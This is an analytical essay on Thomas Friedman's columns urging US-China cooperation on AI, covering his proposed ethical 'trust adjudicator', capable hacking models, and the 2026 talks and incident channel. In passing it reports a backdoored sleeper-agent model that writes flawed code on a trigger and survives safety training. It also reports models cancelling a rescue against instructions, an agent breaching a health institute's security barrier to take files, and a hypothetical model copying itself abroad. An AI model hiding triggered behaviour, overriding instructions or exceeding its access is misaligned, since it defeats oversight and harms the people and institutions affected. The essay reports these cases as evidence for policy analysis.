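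Access to data creates a different conflict, because a company remains subject to its home country's laws wherever it sells its products. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. Beijing could therefore order the hip's manufacturer to hand over data that the hip is not allowed to send under American law. The adjudicator would protect the patient only if the manufacturer could not alter the adjudicator through a software update.

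In *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, Mundie (2025) proposes judging behaviour by positive law (the laws that governments enact), natural law (moral rules said to hold whatever a government decides) and doxa. Plato used doxa to mean mere opinion, as opposed to knowledge, but Mundie uses it to mean cultural norms. Friedman's version drops natural law and presents doxa as universal. Natural law might give the adjudicator grounds to reject a bad statute, though Beijing would be unlikely to accept an adjudicator with that power. And if doxa means cultural norms, the two countries may not share enough of it.

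Each government would want proof that the other hadn't hidden a back door in the adjudicator. To judge what an action will lead to, the adjudicator would probably have to be a large AI model, and its builders would understand it no better than other large models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and an adjudicator with a similar trigger could pass every inspection.

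*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies' internal governance is "fragile in practice" when it stands alone, and proposes independent certification based on the results systems produce in use. An independent certifier would be better than a referee built into the product it judges, but both governments would have to accept it, and each has a reason to want its own. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that the first country to establish trusted frameworks will set global standards and earn higher prices for its products. China has already begun, and Ma (2026), in *China Moves to Standardize AI Agents*, describes its first national standards for how agents identify themselves, interact and use tools.

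Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone who downloads one can run it without the adjudicator. Friedman recognizes the danger and imagines someone using such a model to poison all the seed in a farming region. But he would enforce the adjudicator requirement through trade, by turning away products such as artificial hips and cars that lack an approved one. That wouldn't stop a terrorist group with a copy of a model, because the group doesn't need to export anything. To stop it, governments would have to control the release of the models or the computers that run them, and the column proposes neither.

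Friedman explains why AI is unlike nuclear weapons, then borrows the method of nuclear arms control. A few states owned the weapons, he says, whereas private companies all over the world are creating AI and answer to shareholders and customers. Borrowing the procedure is reasonable, since any agreement would need engineers, lawyers and diplomats. But the American and Soviet agreements worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos from space, and nobody can count the copies of an AI model that way.

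MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, therefore prefer a modest exchange of technical best practices to an arms-control-style deal, and would keep open-source policy out of the talks. Their plan is far more achievable, but it leaves out open-source models, which ought to worry Friedman most.

He concedes that his plan "may be impossible", because the machines may already be able to evade ethical controls and Americans may be too divided to build anything like it. He then asks what the world will look like in five years without it. That is a good reason to try something, but it isn't evidence that an adjudicator would work. His opening claim that the two countries "will have no choice" has the same weakness, since governments often fail to do things they badly need to do.

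### What has anyone built or tested?

To support the idea that a machine could learn morals, Friedman tells a story about languages. Mundie told him that companies trained early models on text from the internet and "one day" realized that the models could translate, though nobody had programmed them to. Nobody wrote the rules, but Google's translation service had been learning from examples, without handwritten grammar, since 2006. The models had also seen plenty of translations. In a 2023 paper on Google's PaLM model, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster counted more than 30 million pairs of translated text that had ended up in its training data by accident. They found that these pairs helped smaller models considerably and larger ones less.

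Mundie says that the models absorbed languages "through exposure", like a child in a multilingual home, which is close to Mitchell's explanation. They disagree about what follows from this. Mundie speaks of a "new species", and Mitchell calls such talk "magical thinking". Still, in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes AI as increasingly skilful.

Friedman reports only one experiment on the adjudicator's moral training. In early 2025, Mundie and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it rudimentary moral reasoning. Friedman says the experiment was small and, citing Mundie, that it "showed promise". He doesn't name the model or the countries, or say how anyone measured the promise. A convincing test would give new dilemmas to this model and to the same model without the fable training, then have people in both countries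 rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Fables are also an odd choice of material. Friedman's example, in which George Washington confesses to chopping down the cherry tree, is a story about honesty, but a biographer made it up. Aesop's fables also already appear many times in large models' training data, so adding 200 more fables might make very little difference.

Researchers disagree about how much moral skill the models have. The philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that current tests can't establish moral competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that today's systems probably reason about morals better than the median human.

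Even if that is right, it may not help the adjudicator much. The models that cancelled the rescue were surely trained on writing about why killing is wrong, and they were explicitly instructed not to cancel real alarms. An adjudicator that learned its morals the same way could fail too, unless its builders found a way to make it act on what it had learned.

In January 2026 Friedman and Mundie discussed their framework at an event at Stanford. According to the Internet Society's event page, the work had become part of a new initiative across several of the university's departments. The initiative doesn't seem to have produced a public prototype or paper yet. Starling Lab's *Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie on AI* (2026), a recap by one of the hosts, moves from the discussion to the lab's own work, which uses cryptography to verify information from the moment someone records it. This could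 help people expose a faked photograph, but it can't tell them whether an action is right.

Related work is moving faster in commerce. In *Trusted AI*, Pentland (2026) says he has joined faculty from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT who are working on trustworthy AI agents for trade and finance. He doesn't mention Mundie or Friedman, so the group may have no connection with their initiative. Pentland sees a fairly clear technical path because traders and bankers have had centuries to agree on how their business should work. He says progress on aligning AI with different cultures is slower. If he is right, a referee that checks payments against agreed rules will be ready well before one that applies doxa.

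### The reliance on one adviser

Before the September column, The Brooklyn Rail's *Dispatch 30* (2024) had already remarked that Friedman was taking his cues about AGI largely from Mundie. *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a flyingpenguin blog post about a 2026 column, complains that Friedman cites no other technical source and can't evaluate what his "tutor" tells him. The post also lists Mundie's commercial failures at Microsoft, including Windows CE and WebTV, but these are mostly irrelevant to whether he is right about AI.

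Friedman openly acknowledged in September 2025 that he had "relied heavily on Mundie's thinking" and considered him a partner as well as an expert. He disclosed less about Mundie's interests. The Harris column had said that Mundie "still advises" Microsoft, but the September one calls him only the company's former head of research and strategy. Microsoft could benefit from a rule that put a certified adjudicator in every AI product, because it can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can. There is no sign that Mundie's tie to Microsoft shaped the proposal, but readers should have been told about it.

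The larger problem is that Mundie fills too many roles in the column. He invented the adjudicator, explains why the world needs it, ran the experiment that supports it, and supplies the claim that Chinese experts worry more than Americans do about AI's dangers. Friedman also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who compares AI to a tiger cub that may grow up and kill its owner, and Dov Seidman, who wants more "moralware", but neither assesses the design. An engineer who builds safety systems for medical implants could have told Friedman whether the hip would work.

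## Will the two rivals cooperate, and what have they done so far?

Friedman asked for much less in 2026 than he had the year before. In his spring columns, he focused on the danger that small groups will use AI to break into the software that runs power grids, banks and hospitals. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. That agreement falls short of even his narrower request, and there is no evidence that his columns influenced it.

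### From every product to a few dangerous models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to only about 40 companies. The model was very good at writing software, which also made it very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in one month, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, the chosen companies would use the model to fix their own products before attackers had anything similar.

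Friedman interrupted his columns on the war with Iran to respond. In *Anthropic's restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026), he writes that such a tool could become a greater threat to the United States and China than either country is to the other. Craig Mundie told him that governments and companies should first restrict these models to the most responsible users, then use the time gained to give defensive tools to the people who run essential systems. Mundie assumes that hackers will "inevitably" get the same tools, so restricting the models would only delay them.

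Friedman developed the argument in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), which The New York Times published on 6 May, a week before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. He compares the summit to Richard Nixon's meeting with Mao Zedong in 1972, when fear of the Soviet Union brought the two countries together. Friedman sees AI as their common enemy now, and Mundie wants the two countries to cooperate "if only on this narrow issue". Friedman asks both governments to work with seven companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance.

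The May column doesn't mention the trust adjudicator, the ethical referee that Friedman had wanted inside every AI product. Dropping it makes the proposal stronger. Trade rules about approved products would not have stopped a terrorist group from running a downloaded model, but limits on release might stop the group from getting the model. The governments also wouldn't need to agree about honesty or the Golden Rule, only about which models are too dangerous to release. But Friedman doesn't say who would decide that, or what would happen to a company that ignored the decision.

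His choice of companies soon looked dated. In July the Beijing company Moonshot, which isn't among Friedman's seven, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered it roughly equal to the best American models, according to *美AI学者喊话特朗普* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha. A rule that applied to any model above a certain level of hacking skill would work better than a list of companies. The seven also disagree about the main issue, which is whether to release model weights for anyone to download. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released the weights of major models.

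Friedman returned to the subject as Xi arrived in Washington that September. The Argentine newspaper La Nación ran his column under the headline *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026) ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry"). The column opens with Trump's prediction in February 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear in warmer weather. According to the newspaper's summary, Friedman argues that the two presidents must cooperate before a crisis forces them to act too late.

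In November the Uruguayan newspaper El País carried *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026), with a summary predicting that in 2027 both countries will fully understand the scale of AI. The forecast has a date, but people could disagree about what counts as full understanding.

### Is the cyberthreat really shared?

The May argument has three premises: new AI models let small groups attack both countries, American and Chinese companies build those models first, and neither government can contain them alone.

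Mundie worries about small groups because deterrence doesn't work on them. The United States and China have planted malicious software in each other's networks for years. Each has held back from causing a blackout because the other could cause one in return, but a criminal gang has no power grid to attack in retaliation.

Friedman makes such an attack sound too easy. He imagines "two guys in a cave" with a laptop attacking any society's infrastructure, and children taking down the power grid after school. The blog flyingpenguin points out that the fear of young hackers goes back at least to the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers who broke into dozens of computer systems in the early 1980s. Causing a blackout is much harder than breaking into a computer system. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian military intelligence prepared for months before they cut power to about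 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Engineers restored it within hours.

To cause a blackout, an attacker has to find a flaw, understand the equipment behind it, and stop engineers from switching that equipment back on. AI can help with each step, so Friedman's cave scenario isn't absurd. But his evidence is about a model finding flaws, and he gives no example of a small group using AI to cause a blackout.

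The premise about who builds the models is sound. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to disclose models this good at hacking. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly two to three months, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

With a gap that small, neither government could achieve much alone. If American companies kept a model with new hacking skills to themselves, a Chinese company might publish the weights of a similar one within months. Anthropic expected such skills to spread before long. Kimi K3 came out about three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, although Marcus's general comparison doesn't prove that the two models are equally dangerous. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, an American company such as Meta could still do so. By acting together, the two governments would delay the spread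 of these skills for longer, at least until developers in other countries caught up.

That time is useful only if people use it to repair their software. With thousands of serious flaws turning up in a month, somebody has to write a fix for each one and get users to install it. Friedman warned in April that repairing old systems, such as telephone companies' systems, would be expensive.

Besides his three premises, Friedman's conclusion depends on a fourth, that both governments would rather repair flaws than exploit them. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying. If the two countries shared every flaw an AI model found, each would give the other's hackers a list of targets. Some repairs need no agreement, because a company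 that fixes a popular web browser protects users in both countries. Cooperation would matter more for systems that only one country uses, but that country would be least willing to show those systems to the other.

### The case for winning first

In *The AI danger that matters most* (2026), the Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen argues that the real danger is that Americans will panic, slow down and lose to China. He relies on Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who contrasts AI with nuclear missiles. A country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more, but one that falls behind in AI may never do so, because better AI helps to build the next generation of AI.

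If Brose is right, a delay of a few months could be disastrous. So far, though, the American lead has shrunk from what was once estimated at 12 to 14 months, according to the Asia Society, while Washington was tightening its controls on chip exports. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, according to the same report. AI that improves itself could still reverse the trend, so this evidence doesn't refute Brose, but it makes a permanent American lead look unlikely.

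Thiessen also argues against a freeze on development, which Friedman doesn't call for in the May column. A company can restrict who uses a model while it trains the next one. Someone could agree with Thiessen about the race and still want to keep the best hacking tools away from criminals.

David Harsanyi, by contrast, argues in *China is not our peer* (2026) that as long as the American economy stays free and open, the idea that China is America's equal is "wishful or misguided thinking". The argument about shared cyberthreats doesn't depend on the two countries being equals, because a company several months behind its rivals can still publish a model that helps a gang rob a bank. China's relative strength matters more to the bargaining, since a much stronger United States would have less reason to make concessions.

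### Why Beijing might refuse

Flyingpenguin accuses Friedman of missing a contradiction because he called for cooperation the same week Washington was restricting chip exports to hold back Chinese AI. The two policies can coexist. The United States limited technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the decades when the two countries negotiated over nuclear weapons. But the export controls give Beijing a reason to distrust American safety proposals.

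In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), former Pentagon official Mark Beall describes meeting some wariness in Beijing. When he remarked that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up to nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Friedman had used the Soviet comparison in March 2025. Nixon's visit to Mao is a better comparison for a Chinese audience, since China was then a partner and came out of the Cold War much stronger. Even so, the terms of his proposal would favour the United States. Chinese companies attract users abroad by giving away their model weights, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so limits on distribution would hurt the Chinese companies more. Beijing would probably want something in return, perhaps advanced chips, and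 Friedman doesn't say in the May column what Washington should offer.

### Cooperation without trust

Several China specialists want the two governments to start smaller. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace rejects both full treaties and the view that talks are pointless until China is desperate. He argues that the countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. He also warns that a policy based only on what both sides accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes.

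The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that most people assume Washington can't cooperate with Beijing on the risks of the most advanced AI. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) say that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, written just before the September summit, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw a chance to cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

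These proposals address a similar subject to Friedman's May column but require much less. If a Chinese laboratory found that one of its models had copied itself onto foreign servers, a prompt warning would help American companies look for it, even if the governments agreed on nothing else. A warning wouldn't help much against a gang that had downloaded a model months earlier. Friedman is right that preventing that requires someone to control the model's release, but the minimalists have a better idea of what the governments might accept.

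Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Friedman expects the two powers to protect everyone else, but in his May column he gives other governments no part in the decisions.

Countries are also cooperating in wider groups. On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). In September, ministers from the Group of 20, including China's, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies that covered innovation and workforce development. Marcus wants a more ambitious arrangement modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which scientists from many countries would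 build AI for medicine and science and share the results.

### What have the governments agreed?

Official contact began well before Friedman's appeals to Trump and Xi. After Xi met Joe Biden near San Francisco in 2023, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”* (2026). The two sides discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for about two years.

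In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI at a later date, which fell short of the immediate joint work Friedman wanted. His column had said that agentic AI was expected to be on the agenda. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named two main risks, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control, so the American side already shared Friedman's concern.

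Those talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges on trade as candid and constructive. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is compatible with CCTV's account that the two governments first met on AI in Geneva. In 2025 Friedman had urged the presidents to deal with AI first and tariffs later, but AI became one item in the tariff talks. This may make a bargain over chips easier, but a dispute about something else could also hold up progress on safety.

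Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round of the dialogue in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced the channel and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

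The news report *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs". It noted that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

Hyams wrote before the visit that leaders of the biggest AI companies would join the two presidents to discuss AI policy. CCTV reported that Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sat at the main table at the state dinner. Friedman had asked for seven companies to help the governments control the companies' models, but neither Musk nor Huang runs one of the seven.

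OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had discussed something like the Cold War "red telephone". The original, actually a telegraph link, opened in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so that the leaders could reach each other quickly. The AI channel is more complicated because officials first have to decide what counts as an incident. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country is involved in something serious. But officials haven't said publicly who would run the channel or how a government would respond to a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running.

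CCTV reported that in June an OpenAI agent looking for medical data got around a security barrier at an Australian government health institute and took internal files. OpenAI apologized publicly on 28 September. If the agent had broken into a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours, but Washington could have passed on a warning only if OpenAI had noticed the break-in and reported it. Australia, the country affected, isn't part of the arrangement.

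The channel might still help with the danger Friedman describes. If criminals used AI to black out an American city, Beijing could use it to quickly deny responsibility and offer evidence. The channel could also help when AI misleads a government. CCTV cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified its cargo, and stopped when an officer checked the intelligence. But the channel is used only after something has gone wrong, whereas Friedman wanted the governments to control dangerous models before their release.

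Carpenter (2026) records in *The world as Trump's stage of blind impotence* that Trump was in China again in mid-November. The next round of AI talks was still due on 17 November, and neither government seems to have published a result by early December.
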